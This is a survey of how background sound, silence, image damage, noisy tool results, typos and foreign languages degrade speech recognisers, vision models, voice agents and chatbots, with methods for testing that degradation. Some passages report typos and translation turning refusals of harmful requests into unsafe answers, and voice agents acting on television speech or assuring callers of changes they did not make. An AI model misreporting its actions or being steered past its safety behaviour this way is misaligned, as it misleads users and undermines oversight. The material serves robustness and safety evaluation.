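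Steady random hiss seems to be a mild test for recent systems. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a study of speech recognition, found that hiss at 10 dB had little effect on the overall word error rate, although strong echo raised it for some models. *AudioJudge* (2025) added hiss to spoken answers that GPT-4o-Audio was grading. Even at 1 dB, between 73% and 93% of its verdicts stayed the same, depending on the type of verdict, and some of the changes may have been ordinary variation between runs. Hiss contains no words, so these results offer little reassurance about background speech, such as when a police officer uses one of these systems in a room with a television on.

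*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tests nine speech models on audio with harsher damage. It adds echo and noise down to 0 dB. It also inserts silence equal to 25%, 50% or 75% of a recording's length and blanks out 10%, 20% or 30% of the sound, in order to remove information entirely and make the model rely on learned language patterns. Other benchmarks test specifically for text that models produce when the audio is silent.

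### A recent benchmark for images

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models that answer questions about pictures. It applied 49 kinds of alteration, most at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. On the more visual of its two question sets, the nine main models answered between 85% and 91% correctly with unaltered pictures.

How bad a picture looked to a person was a poor guide to how much it hurt the models. Severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 percentage points on average, while the mildest setting of glass blur, which scrambles pixels as frosted glass does, lowered them by 8.1. The worst setting lowered one model's score by 34 points. Resampling (changing a picture's resolution) and stretching were especially harmful, and software often resamples a picture before the model receives it. A tester who picks noise by eye, or assumes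 that stronger damage is always harder for the models, could easily miss the most harmful settings.

Most settings did little harm to accuracy, but for one of the weaker models, 13 of the 133 lowered it by more than a tenth of its value on clean inputs. An average over all the settings doesn't show these large drops.

### AgentNoiseBench

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, applied the idea to agents that talk to users and operate software tools. They began with large logs of real interactions between users and agents, and looked for kinds of noise that were both common and costly. They settled on ten:

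- Noise from users: ambiguous instructions, contradictory instructions, irrelevant detail, changes of topic, and questions that probe the limits of what is allowed.
- Noise from tools: outright failures, incomplete responses, wrong facts, misleading remarks, and irrelevant data.

In one example, an airline passenger asks how many suitcases a booking includes, and the correct tool result is one suitcase. In the noisy versions, the tool reports that the service is unavailable, omits some fields, returns a first-class booking with three suitcases, or adds that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags free.

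The kinds of noise are therefore realistic, but Wang and colleagues then made the individual cases difficult on purpose. A language model writes the noise, following a prompt. They revised this prompt repeatedly to find the version that most reduced the performance of a reference agent, OpenAI's o3, on condition that the task stayed solvable:

best prompt = the prompt that maximises o3's loss of performance, among prompts that keep the task solvable

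AgentNoiseBench then fixed the prompt and used it for every model. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it means the noise is partly selected for its effect, as an attacker's would be. Such selection can inflate the failure rate. In a simplified case where an agent fails on 5% of ordinary noisy messages, a tester who writes ten independent versions of each message and keeps the worst will see the agent fail on about 40% of them. AgentNoiseBench tunes one general prompt rather than each message, so it could inflate the rate less, but nobody has measured by how much.

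Across 24 models, noise lowered the success rate by an average of 20.8% relative to each model's clean score. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, GPT-5.2 completed 81% of tasks without noise, 72% with noise from users and 61% with noise from tools. Tool noise was generally worse than user noise, which Wang and colleagues explain by the agent's dependence on tools for facts. A model can't guess the contents of a booking the way it can often guess what a muddled user meant. Noise in the middle of a task usually did more damage than noise near the beginning or the end. On τ²-bench, o3 lost fewer points to tool noise than any other model, even though the noise prompt had been tuned against it.

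The breakdown by kind of noise is less reliable than the overall result. GPT-4.1's success rate on delivery tasks without noise is 38.0% in the user-noise table and 48.6% in the tool-noise table, a larger gap than many of the effects in those tables. On one question set, three models have identical rows of results. One of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores 44% there without noise, but its average over that set and a second one is 17%. At least some of these entries must be mistakes.

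Some tasks probably also became unsolvable. If a tool wrongly reports three suitcases and nothing contradicts it, even a careful agent will repeat the error.

For these reasons, 20.8% can't serve as the conditional rate in the overall-rate formula. The kinds of noise were chosen based on the logs, but the paper doesn't describe weighting the scores by how often each kind occurred. Other fault-injection tests break tools in fixed ways and avoid the tuning.

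### Recorded, synthetic and replayed noise

A tester can get noise from three sources. Recorded noise is damage already present in a collection of recordings, scans or messages. Synthetic noise is damage the tester adds to clean inputs. Replayed noise comes from real past sessions that the tester reruns with a new model.

| Source | Advantage | Drawback | Clean control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The damage is real | Several causes are mixed, often unknown | Rarely exists |
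| Synthetic | Cause and strength are known | May not resemble real damage | The undamaged original |
| Replayed | Kinds and frequencies come from use | Needs access to private sessions | Someone has to reconstruct it |

Shah and colleagues describe a trade-off in using crowdsourced recordings. These may give a fair picture of average performance, but they combine cheap microphones, background noise and unfamiliar accents, so it is hard to tell what caused a poor result. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a paper on speech recognition in more than 1,600 languages, partly addresses this by sorting existing recordings by their automatically estimated noise level. Errors were more common in the noisiest recordings and nearly constant across the rest. But noisy recordings may also differ from quiet ones in who is speaking and what they say.

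Speech Robust Bench also lacks this control for its recordings of real dinner parties and meetings. It compares their word error rate with that of professionally read audiobooks. The increase reflects interruptions, slang and half-finished sentences as well as noise, so it is not an excess failure rate. A tester can instead record one conversation with two microphones, one close to the speaker and one across the room, and use the close recording as the control.

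For sound, the best compromise is often to add real recorded noise to clean speech. Shah and colleagues include such mixtures at set noise levels, which allows exact control and is more realistic than adding hiss. But people raise their voices in a noisy room, and adding noise to a calm recording doesn't reproduce that.

### Missing frequencies and missing conduct

Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions sampled at roughly their real-world frequencies. But their benchmark gives all 15 kinds of corruption equal weight, so frost on the lens counts as much as JPEG compression. Later benchmarks have mostly done the same, presumably because real-world frequencies are hard to determine.

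The results for pictures show how much the weighting matters. Suppose that damaged pictures are of only two kinds, severely darkened ones, which lower accuracy by 1.6 points, and ones with mild glass blur, which lower it by 8.1. For the same model, the average loss is 4.9 points with equal weights, 2.3 if nine in ten damaged pictures are dark, and 7.5 if nine in ten are blurred. Readers can apply their own weights only if a benchmark publishes a separate result for every kind and strength of damage, rather than just an average.

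Accuracy scores have a different limitation. They don't separate honest failures from silent ones, and this applies to Saxena and colleagues' multiple-choice scoring. Word error rate also counts every word equally, so dropping the "not" from "do not send the payment" in a 1,000-word transcript raises the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. AgentNoiseBench comes closer to measuring conduct, because one of its metrics accepts a correct result only if every step towards it was valid. But its main score is still the share of tasks completed.

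Testers can close this second gap by applying the existing kinds of damage to tests that already examine conduct, such as requests a model should refuse or purchases it should confirm first, and grading both the replies and the actions. The result would still be a conditional rate, but it would cover the failures that matter most.

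## Speech: silence, static and background voices

Some speech products convert speech to text and then pass it to a language model, as in the Utah police report. Others use a single model that takes in sound and replies directly. In both designs, the system can process sounds not meant for it as words, and an agent may act on them.

### How a speech recogniser produces text

Much of the research concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and that anyone can download. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe how they trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts from the internet. It works in three steps:

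1. Software cuts the recording into 30-second windows, pads any shorter window with silence, and measures the sound's energy at each pitch 100 times a second.
2. An encoder converts these measurements into numbers that describe the sound.
3. A decoder writes the transcript one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). It chooses each token using both the encoder's numbers and the text it has already written.

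The decoder is therefore a language model with access to sound. For a sound *a*, it gives a transcript of *n* tokens the probability

P(*w₁*, …, *wₙ* | *a*) = Π P(*wₜ* | *w₁*, …, *wₜ₋₁*, *a*)

When speech is clear, the sound determines nearly every token. When the sound is weak, many tokens fit it about equally well, and each token's probability approaches what it would be given the earlier text alone. The decoder then continues with whatever usually came next in its training transcripts. Early versions of Whisper, for example, tended to guess speakers' names, almost always wrongly, because many training transcripts included names that the sound didn't reveal. Radford and colleagues stopped this by briefly fine-tuning the model on transcripts without names.

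The same learned language patterns probably help in moderate noise, because the decoder can use them to fill in a partly masked word. When Radford and colleagues mixed pub noise into read speech, Whisper made fewer errors than all 14 comparison models at signal-to-noise ratios below 10 dB.

Whisper was trained on some windows without speech and can mark a window as containing none. The probability of that marker was not reliable enough alone, so Radford and colleagues discard a window only if that probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the decoded text is below −1 (about 37% per token). An invented sentence can pass this filter if the decoder assigns it a high enough probability. Text from one window can also influence the next, so an early mistake may spread. Their paper lists transcripts completely unrelated to the audio among Whisper's known faults.

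### Invented passages in real conversations

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often OpenAI's Whisper service invents text when transcribing speech. They used interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. In spring 2023 they ran 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, through Whisper twice. Invented passages tended to differ between runs, so they checked by hand the segments whose two transcripts disagreed. They found invented text in 187 segments (1.4%), or nearly five for each hour of audio. The true number was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that came out the same both times.

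About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up relationship or illness, or a false claim of authority. In one case, a speaker said a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people. The invented sentences look like the rest of the transcript, so these errors are easy to miss.

Inventions appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% from the control group. Pauses may explain part of the gap. On average, segments from people with aphasia had no detectable voice for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the control group. In Koenecke and colleagues' regression, a difference of that size was associated with about 28% higher odds of an invention. The researchers didn't alter the recordings, so this is a correlation, not an excess failure rate.

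By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. Ordinary variation between runs can't explain such a large fall, since these segments had produced invented text in 312 of their 374 earlier runs. But retesting only old failures misses new ones, and Koenecke and colleagues found one in a separate random sample of 250 segments. That rate would mean about 50 new failures across the whole collection, although a single case is very weak evidence for any rate.

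The same problem affects their comparison with other companies, which used the 187 segments they had chosen because Whisper failed on them. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller firms invented no text on these segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the fault was specific to OpenAI. However, other recognisers may fail on different recordings. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which describes a modified version of Whisper, reports no harmful inventions on the same recordings but repetitive loops on 10 of them.

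### Recordings in which nobody speaks

If nobody speaks in a clip, any words in the transcript are errors, so a tester doesn't need a human transcript for comparison. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, collected 301,317 clips without speech, mostly everyday sounds from YouTube, and added some silence and static. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of them.

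The invented text was repetitive. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of the inventions and "thanks for watching" another tenth, which suggests that Whisper learned these phrases from video captions. A rarer output, "okay", may matter more for an agent. It made up about 0.9% of the inventions, or roughly 1 in every 260 clips. If an agent has just asked whether to place an order and the hum of a fan is transcribed as "okay", the agent could treat it as consent.

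Clip length had a large effect on how often Whisper invented text. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 clips to set lengths, and Whisper produced text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. Testing only ten-second clips would therefore badly underestimate the rate. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths.

In another experiment, they took 80 spoken recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added non-speech sounds before or after the speech, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 9 dB. They detected inventions or loops in 0.3% of the transcripts with one second of added sound and in 44.5% with thirty seconds. The rate was similar (46.1%) when the noise also ran under the speech. Across all lengths, adding silence instead was nearly as disruptive as adding sound (17.1% against 21.1%). The speech was still clear in the silent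 versions, so those failures came from the added silence.

### Why published rates differ

Published failure rates for the same model range from under half of clips to nearly all of them, depending on the recordings, the software settings and the definition of a failure. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (*Calm-Whisper*, 2025) counted any output as a failure on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short clips of city sounds. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, 2026) used the same clips but counted only text that remained after Whisper's no-speech filter. Zolkepli (*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 2026) tested 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room, and reported two figures.

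| Study of Whisper large-v3 | Clips | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | City sounds | Any output | 99.97% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | City sounds | Any output left after the filter | 76.08% |
| Barański and colleagues | Mixed sounds, static and silence | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | Room tone | Any output | 100% |
| Zolkepli | Room tone | Words | 61.9% |

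A stray full stop counts in some rows but not in others. Invented words also differ in importance. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 55.2% of the clips were transcribed as "so", which a reader would hardly notice, while 8.5% of the invented transcripts were longer than five tokens.

The rate also depends on the recogniser's design. Wang and colleagues found that a recogniser that labels each slice of sound separately, and can label a slice blank, produced output on only 13.52% of the same city sounds. A larger model doesn't necessarily have a lower rate. With the filter on, the medium-sized Whisper produced text on 14.52% of the city sounds, about a fifth of the rate for large-v3.

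A common remedy is a voice activity detector, which removes stretches without speech before the audio reaches the recogniser. In Barański and colleagues' tests, a good detector cut the share of transcripts with detected invented text from 21.3% to 0.2%, while a weaker one cut it only to 12.5%. Wang and colleagues report that a version of the better detector was right on only 61% of clips in a different collection of everyday sounds. A detector also can't be expected to remove television dialogue, since that is speech.

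### How cutting audio to speech hides the failure

Whisper is no longer the most accurate recogniser, but its failures still matter. According to Zolkepli, people download large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month, roughly eight times as often as its nearest open rival. Some popular software for running it also omits the no-speech filter. Zolkepli tested the models without that filter, then ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of seven collections of recordings and counted two faults: words transcribed where a voice detector found no speech, and the same token appearing at least six times in a row.

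| Collection | Contents | Clips with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube, heavy background noise | 54.70% |
| AMI | Meetings, distant microphones | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | Conference calls | 0.39% |
| People's Speech, "dirty" part | Clean audio, unreliable transcripts | 0.11% |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary debates | 0.05% |
| People's Speech, clean part | Curated read speech | 0.01% |

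Whisper's failure rate is more than 100 times higher on AudioSet than on GigaSpeech, although both draw on YouTube. GigaSpeech includes only the parts of recordings where someone speaks, so it lacks the silence and music on which Whisper fails. Most datasets for training and testing speech recognisers are cut in a similar way, so a developer who relies on them will conclude that the problem is rare.

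Zolkepli links the rates to recording quality, but the share of clips without speech may explain most of the spread. On sounds that people had labelled as voice-free, large-v3 wrote words 89.9% of the time. If it did the same on AudioSet, a rate of 54.70% would mean that about 61% of the clips had no detectable speech. For GigaSpeech, the share would be less than half a percent. Each figure in the table is closer to an overall rate for one kind of traffic than to a conditional rate for clips without speech. A product that records continuously may resemble AudioSet, and one that records only while the user holds a button may resemble GigaSpeech.

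Developers often train newer, smaller recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, after filtering out text that Whisper invented. Zolkepli argues that this filtering leaves almost no training recordings whose correct transcript is empty, so the new model has no chance to learn to leave a transcript blank.

### Training a recogniser to stay silent

Adding recordings without speech to the training data, each paired with an empty transcript, can reduce the text a model produces from noise, but training on these recordings alone can ruin it for real speech. When Wang and colleagues trained Whisper's whole decoder only on such recordings, the share of city sounds that produced any text fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate on real speech rose to 100%. They got a better result by adjusting only three of the decoder's 20 attention heads, the components that determine which earlier material affects the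 next token. This reduced the share of city sounds that produced any text to 15.51% and raised the error rate on clean speech by only 0.07 percentage points.

A less extreme example is a Malay version of Whisper, whose developers added non-speech recordings to its training data. In Zolkepli's tests it wrote words on only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase. It correctly transcribed only 41.1% of a set of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli concludes that it had learned to avoid writing rather than to detect silence. Its specialisation in Malay may account for part of its lower accuracy on the short phrases, which came from 83 languages.

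Zolkepli's own experiment gives clearer evidence. Zolkepli started with a list of phrases that Whisper tends to output when nobody has said them, such as "thank you for watching". A speech synthesiser read the more common ones aloud to make recordings for which the phrase was the correct transcript. Zolkepli then trained 33 pairs of models from large-v3. Both models in a pair used the same settings and trained on the same mix of non-speech recordings and some ordinary speech, but only one also trained on the synthesised phrases.

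Adding the phrases to training reduced invented words on real recordings without voices in 31 of the 33 pairs, and improved the transcription of phrases that were actually spoken in 32, even though it lowered the share of training examples with empty transcripts from 77% to about 47%. Among models trained without the phrases, those that kept their accuracy in English transcribed only 51% to 60% of the spoken phrases, fewer than before the extra training.

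The model that Zolkepli rates best improved on both sides:

| Measure | large-v3 | After training with spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Words on silent clips | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Words on real recordings without voices | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases transcribed correctly | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Average character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 39.8% |

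The 2.4% is one clip out of 42, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to about 12%. The 47.8% comes from 4,421 clips and is the better guide to real audio, but the 99.9% beside it is inflated because Zolkepli selected those clips after they had made large-v3 fail. Accuracy across languages also got noticeably worse, which an English-only test would have missed.

An otherwise identical model trained without the spoken phrases produced words on fewer of the real recordings (15.0%), but it transcribed only 51.1% of the spoken phrases. Measuring only invented words would have made it look like the better model. The experiment doesn't show that the phrases were essential, because Zolkepli did not train a third set of models with the same amount of other speech, which might also have helped.

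Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found the same trade-off with a method that requires no training. They altered the decoder's internal values while it ran, to suppress a pattern associated with invented text. Applied to every input, this cut the failure rate on one set of everyday sounds from 44.25% to 1.50%, but in their development tests it also rejected 9.69% of clear speech. When they applied it only to inputs that Whisper already rated as possibly containing no speech, the failure rate was 8.38% and the system rejected 1.85% of clear speech. For an assistant that takes emergency calls, rejecting clear speech could easily be the more serious failure.

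### Models that take in sound directly

In a product with a separate speech recogniser, a developer can inspect the transcript before the language model acts on it. Models that take in sound directly, such as GPT-4o, have no intermediate transcript. OpenAI reported only anecdotal evidence that noise weakened GPT-4o's safety behaviour.

OpenAI's formal tests could not have measured the effect. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's safety behaviour across three of its standard voices and 27 voices from people in many countries, and found no difference. The synthetic test speech varied in accent but not in background noise or crosstalk. OpenAI also scored only the text of the answers in most of the tests, which would not reveal a change in the model's own voice.

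In rare cases, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice. OpenAI tested the separate program that checks the model's voice for such deviations. In English, the program caught every meaningful deviation in the test set, and about 4% of its alarms were false. OpenAI does not report results separately for noisy calls, and explanations that blame a noisy microphone for the imitation are speculation.

Sound can also affect answers to written questions. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, gave six openly available models text questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, with unrelated audio attached. The audio was five seconds of silence, five seconds of faint static, or a recording of a sound such as rain or an animal. They measured accuracy and the share of answers that switched between right and wrong.

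Most of the effect did not show up in accuracy. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 79.15% of the mathematics questions correctly both with and without the silence. Yet 10.16% of its answers changed, half of them for the better and half for the worse. The excess failure rate was therefore zero, although the silence may have affected many individual answers.

Some of those changes were probably ordinary variation between runs. Li and colleagues did not rerun the clean questions to measure this, but only 5.7% of the same model's answers changed when static replaced silence. Ordinary variation is presumably no larger than that, so at least 4 of the 10 percentage points probably came from attaching any audio at all.

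Accuracy on the science questions fell measurably for another model, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, from 78.84% to 76.28% with silence and to 74.40% with static. With static, about 123 of the 1,172 answers changed from right to wrong and about 71 changed from wrong to right. McNemar's statistic for those counts is 13.4, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop.

Longer and louder audio generally did more harm, and larger models were less affected. Telling the models to focus on the useful input made little consistent difference. Taking a majority vote over eight answers more than halved the rate at which Qwen's mathematics answers changed, to 4.3%, but required eight times as much computation. The models were all fairly small, and the questions tested knowledge and reasoning. A similar change between refusing and complying would matter more. Testers could measure it with the same design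 by replacing the science questions with requests that the model should refuse.

### Voice agents and background television

Two benchmarks from 2026 test agents that talk to customers and change their accounts. The first, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), tested voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer service tasks. The models completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. GPT-5, a text model, completed 85%.

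The realistic conditions combined street and indoor noise, dropped fragments of sound, varied accents, and callers who interrupted or spoke to someone else, so noise alone doesn't explain the fall. Ray and colleagues found that accents did the most damage, though mainly for some providers. In one transcript, a customer exchanging a jigsaw puzzle said "give me a moment" to somebody else, and the agent broke off its question to reply. That mistake was harmless, but an agent that can't distinguish remarks addressed to it from other speech might also act on an instruction meant for another person.

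In the second benchmark, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, put fourteen voice systems through calls to an electricity company's billing line. An AI model played the caller, and software added one of four backgrounds:

| Background | Calls completed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television news | 8.6% |

As with pictures, the strength of the noise is a poor guide to whether it will cause trouble. Meyer and colleagues set each background to 0.3% of a reference level for speech energy, or about 25 dB below speech. Street noise at that level did no visible harm, but television reduced the number of successes by more than three quarters, probably because it contained clear words. Some agents answered the newsreader, treated the broadcast as part of the caller's request, or cut off their own replies.

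Part of the drop may come from the settings, because Meyer and colleagues ran at least two of the systems without noise reduction. A company that tuned its own product might do better. The calls with and without television also weren't exact pairs, because each task ran only three times and the backgrounds rotated between runs. But a gap of 30 points across hundreds of calls is too large for the mix of tasks to explain.

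These completion rates don't show what the agents did wrong. Meyer and colleagues checked for one kind of unauthorised action: using or disclosing account information before verifying the caller. Agents passed this check in 99.0% of calls. This is limited evidence of good behaviour, because the software blocked account access until verification succeeded, and agents that never completed verification also passed. The figure also combines all four backgrounds, so it can't show whether television made violations more common.

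A second check required exactly the right account changes, and only 54.8% of calls passed it. A call could fail this check because the agent forgot a payment or because it made one nobody requested. The agent had also failed in 54.2% of the calls that the simulated caller rated successful, often after giving an assurance that didn't match its actions.

Other tests cover parts of the problem. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, lists one that scores responses to background speech and to talk meant for other people. It also lists one that scores whether a model asks for clarification when it can't answer the audio, which is close to measuring honest failures. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) describes tests that check the final contents of a database. These tests can catch an unwanted order, but not a private detail that an agent read aloud to the wrong person.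 None of the results described here shows how much background noise changes the rate of wrongful compliance or unauthorised action, which is what a safety evaluator would most like to know.

### A recipe for testing conduct in noisy speech

An evaluator could measure that rate with existing methods. The spoken requests should come from tests of conduct, such as those that check whether the model refuses requests it should refuse, confirms purchases first, and opens accounts only after verification. People should record the requests, since synthetic voices lack much of what makes real speech difficult. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) uses human recordings with false starts, self-corrections and hesitations. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* recommends choosing speakers and instructions that match the product's real use, and noting any echo or microphone noise already present.

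The tester then adds noise at a known signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which in decibels is

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(*P*ₛ / *P*ₙ)

Here *P*ₛ is the average power of the speech and *P*ₙ that of the noise, and power is the average of the squared sound values. To reach a target of *R* decibels, the tester multiplies the noise signal by

*g* = √(*P*ₛ / (*P*ₙ × 10^(*R*/10)))

If speech and noise start with equal power, a target of 10 dB gives *g* = 0.32. The tester should measure *P*ₛ only while someone is speaking. In a recording that is half pauses, averaging over the whole length would halve the measured power and make the noise 3 dB too quiet.

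Reasonable levels are 25 dB, near where television disrupted the billing calls; 10 dB, about where Whisper began to outperform competing models in pub noise; and 0 dB, where the noise is as strong as the speech. At each level the tester can use four backgrounds: street noise, café chatter, a television programme, and the same programme played backwards. The reversed programme has the same loudness and similar sounds but no intelligible words, so comparing it with the original shows how much of the harm comes from the words.

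Several controls are needed to interpret the results:

- Clean runs: several for each request, saved in the same file format as the noisy ones.
- Added silence: if noise makes a recording longer, another version has silence of the same length, because length alone can cause inventions.
- Empty recordings: at least 1,000 clips without speech, from one second to over thirty, for which the system should do nothing.
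- Real short replies: people actually say "okay", "no" and "thank you", so that a system which ignores everything doesn't get a perfect score.
- Human listeners: someone who doesn't know the script writes down each noisy request, to show whether the words were still audible.
- Caller checks: if an AI model plays the caller, a person reviews a sample of its calls. Meyer and colleagues had to exclude 305 of 4,200 calls because the simulated caller departed from its instructions.

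The test should use the complete product, including its voice detector and noise reduction, because a result for the model alone may not apply to what customers use. If the system keeps a transcript of what it heard, the tester should save it. Without it, it is hard to tell an agent that misheard "don't pay" as "pay" from one that heard correctly and paid anyway.

In the main test, the tester runs each of the 200 requests five times clean and three times with each combination of four backgrounds and three levels, for a total of 8,200 runs. The tester grades the words and actions in each run by the outcome classes described earlier, and reports the excess failure rate separately for each background and level.

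## Written input: misspellings, pasted debris and bad scans

Written input can be noisy too, although it looks cleaner than sound because each character arrives exactly as the user's device sent it. The user may have hit the wrong key, copied clutter from a web page along with a question, or uploaded a scan that software misread before the text reached the model.

### How misspellings change what a model reads

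Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed list of words and word fragments, and replaces each token with its number on the list. A common word such as "prescription" typically has its own number. "Prescirption" isn't on the list, so the tokeniser splits it into fragments, perhaps "pres", "cir" and "ption", whose numbers are unrelated to the number for the whole word. Many tokenisers also attach a space to the word that follows it. A doubled space, or an invisible character copied from a web page, can therefore change the tokens while the text looks normal to a reader.

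The model usually recovers a misspelled word from its fragments and the surrounding words. David and colleagues report that ordinary typos don't change the substance of replies. A typo rotated the model's internal representation by 43° to 56° at the damaged token, but most of the effect had faded about ten tokens later.

Typos that produce another real word are harder to detect. If a user types "now" for "not", the tokeniser outputs the usual token for "now", so the model can detect the mistake only from context. "Do now send the payment" is odd enough to suggest a typo, but "the patient is now allergic to penicillin" is a normal sentence.

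Japanese provides a test of both kinds of error, because people type the sound of a word in Roman letters and software converts it into Japanese characters. In one example from *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), a typing slip turns "tango" (word) into "hango", which the software converts into a meaningless mixture of characters. Such errors lowered accuracy substantially, but choosing the wrong word from several that sound the same had almost no effect, even when it changed the meaning of the sentence, possibly because the rest of the question still contained enough information. This is reassuring for exam questions, which usually have only one sensible reading, but a four-word instruction to an agent gives the model much less context.

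Larger models may cope better, but the evidence is mixed. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes adding typos to between 1 and 16 tokens of each question. Large models lost some accuracy, but less than small ones. The test used only questions that each model had already answered correctly, so it counted right answers that typos made wrong but not wrong answers that typos made right. It therefore overstates the excess failure rate.

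*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Korean typos lowered performance whatever the model's size. Korean script groups letters into syllable blocks, and computers normally store each block as one character, so a single wrong letter replaces the whole character. Good results on English typos may therefore not predict results for Korean users. The paper also found that a simple detector could recognise typos from a model's internal state, even kinds of typo the detector wasn't trained on. A developer with access to that state could use such a detector to make an agent ask for confirmation before acting on a message with typos.

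These studies measure task performance, not conduct. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports the result closest to safety training. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and replies, improved results on clean inputs but may have made models more vulnerable to typos. That would be consistent with safety training covering mostly clean conversations, although the paper doesn't test refusals.

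### Misspelled requests that a model should refuse

*Can Typos Cause Harm?* (Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) tested several open-source models on harmful requests altered with realistic changes, such as typos and paraphrases. The changes turned some refusals into unsafe answers and some unsafe answers into refusals.

Chance also produces movement in both directions. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open models, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The prompts never changed, yet between 18% and 28% of them drew refusals on some runs and compliance on others. These figures include any prompt for which even one of the 20 runs differed from the rest. A prompt that draws compliance on 1% of runs would have about an 18% chance of being counted, so two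 single runs of the same prompt would disagree much less often than the figures suggest.

The share of answers that flip is a poor measure of what typos do, even with a rerun of the clean request for comparison. Suppose a model refuses a clean request with probability *p* and the misspelled version with probability *q*. Two clean runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), while a clean and a misspelled run disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The difference between them is

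excess flip rate = (*p* − *q*)(2*p* − 1)

If typos lower the refusal rate from 90% to 80%, the share of pairs that disagree rises from 18% to 26%. If they raise the refusal rate from 90% to 100%, the share falls to 10%, so the answers look more stable even though the model's behaviour changed just as much. At *p* = 50%, the excess flip rate is zero however much the typos change the refusal rate. The formula works best for requests that a model almost always refuses, where the excess flip rate is close to *p* − *q*. In general, it is safer to report the change in the refusal rate, with breaks and fixes counted separately.

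Some researchers use random edits as an attack and count the attack as successful if any of many tries works. This overstates the rate for a single message, as does keeping only the worst of ten noisy versions.

### Requests that the model does not understand

A model can also avoid giving a harmful answer because it didn't understand the question. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, call this "safety-by-failure". They translated harmful requests into other languages and gave them to three models that accept text and pictures. Two of them, PALO and PARROT, gave unsafe answers to 24% to 33% of requests in languages they handled well, such as English and Spanish. PALO's rate was only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, but it rarely refused requests in those languages. Instead, it described imaginary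 pictures, repeated filler text or wrote about something else.

The third model, Qwen3-VL, was trained on multilingual data throughout. It gave unsafe answers to 3% of the English requests, 13% of the Hindi and 16% of the Bengali. Qwen3-VL could read the languages in which PALO seemed safest, and they were among the languages in which Qwen3-VL gave unsafe answers most often.

The pattern was similar when the harmful request was written inside a picture. PALO's unsafe rate reached 35% for English text but was at most 4% for Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, with almost no refusals. Qwen3-VL gave unsafe answers in 5% to 16% of cases and refused in 4% to 21%. Malik and colleagues treat those refusals as a sign of genuine safety, which they partly are, but at least 63% of Qwen3-VL's answers were neither unsafe nor refusals, and some of these may have been misunderstandings too.

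A foreign language isn't noise, but heavy misspelling or blur could have the same effect. Let *c* be the share of harmful requests that a model understands and *u* the share of those that it answers unsafely. If requests it doesn't understand never lead to unsafe answers, then

unsafe rate = *c* × *u*

Suppose a model understands every clean request and answers 4% of them unsafely. Noise halves the share it understands but raises *u* from 4% to 6%, so the measured rate falls to 3%. The excess failure rate is negative, even though the model is now 50% more likely to answer unsafely when it understands a request. A later model with the same *u* that understood every noisy request would have a measured rate of 6%.

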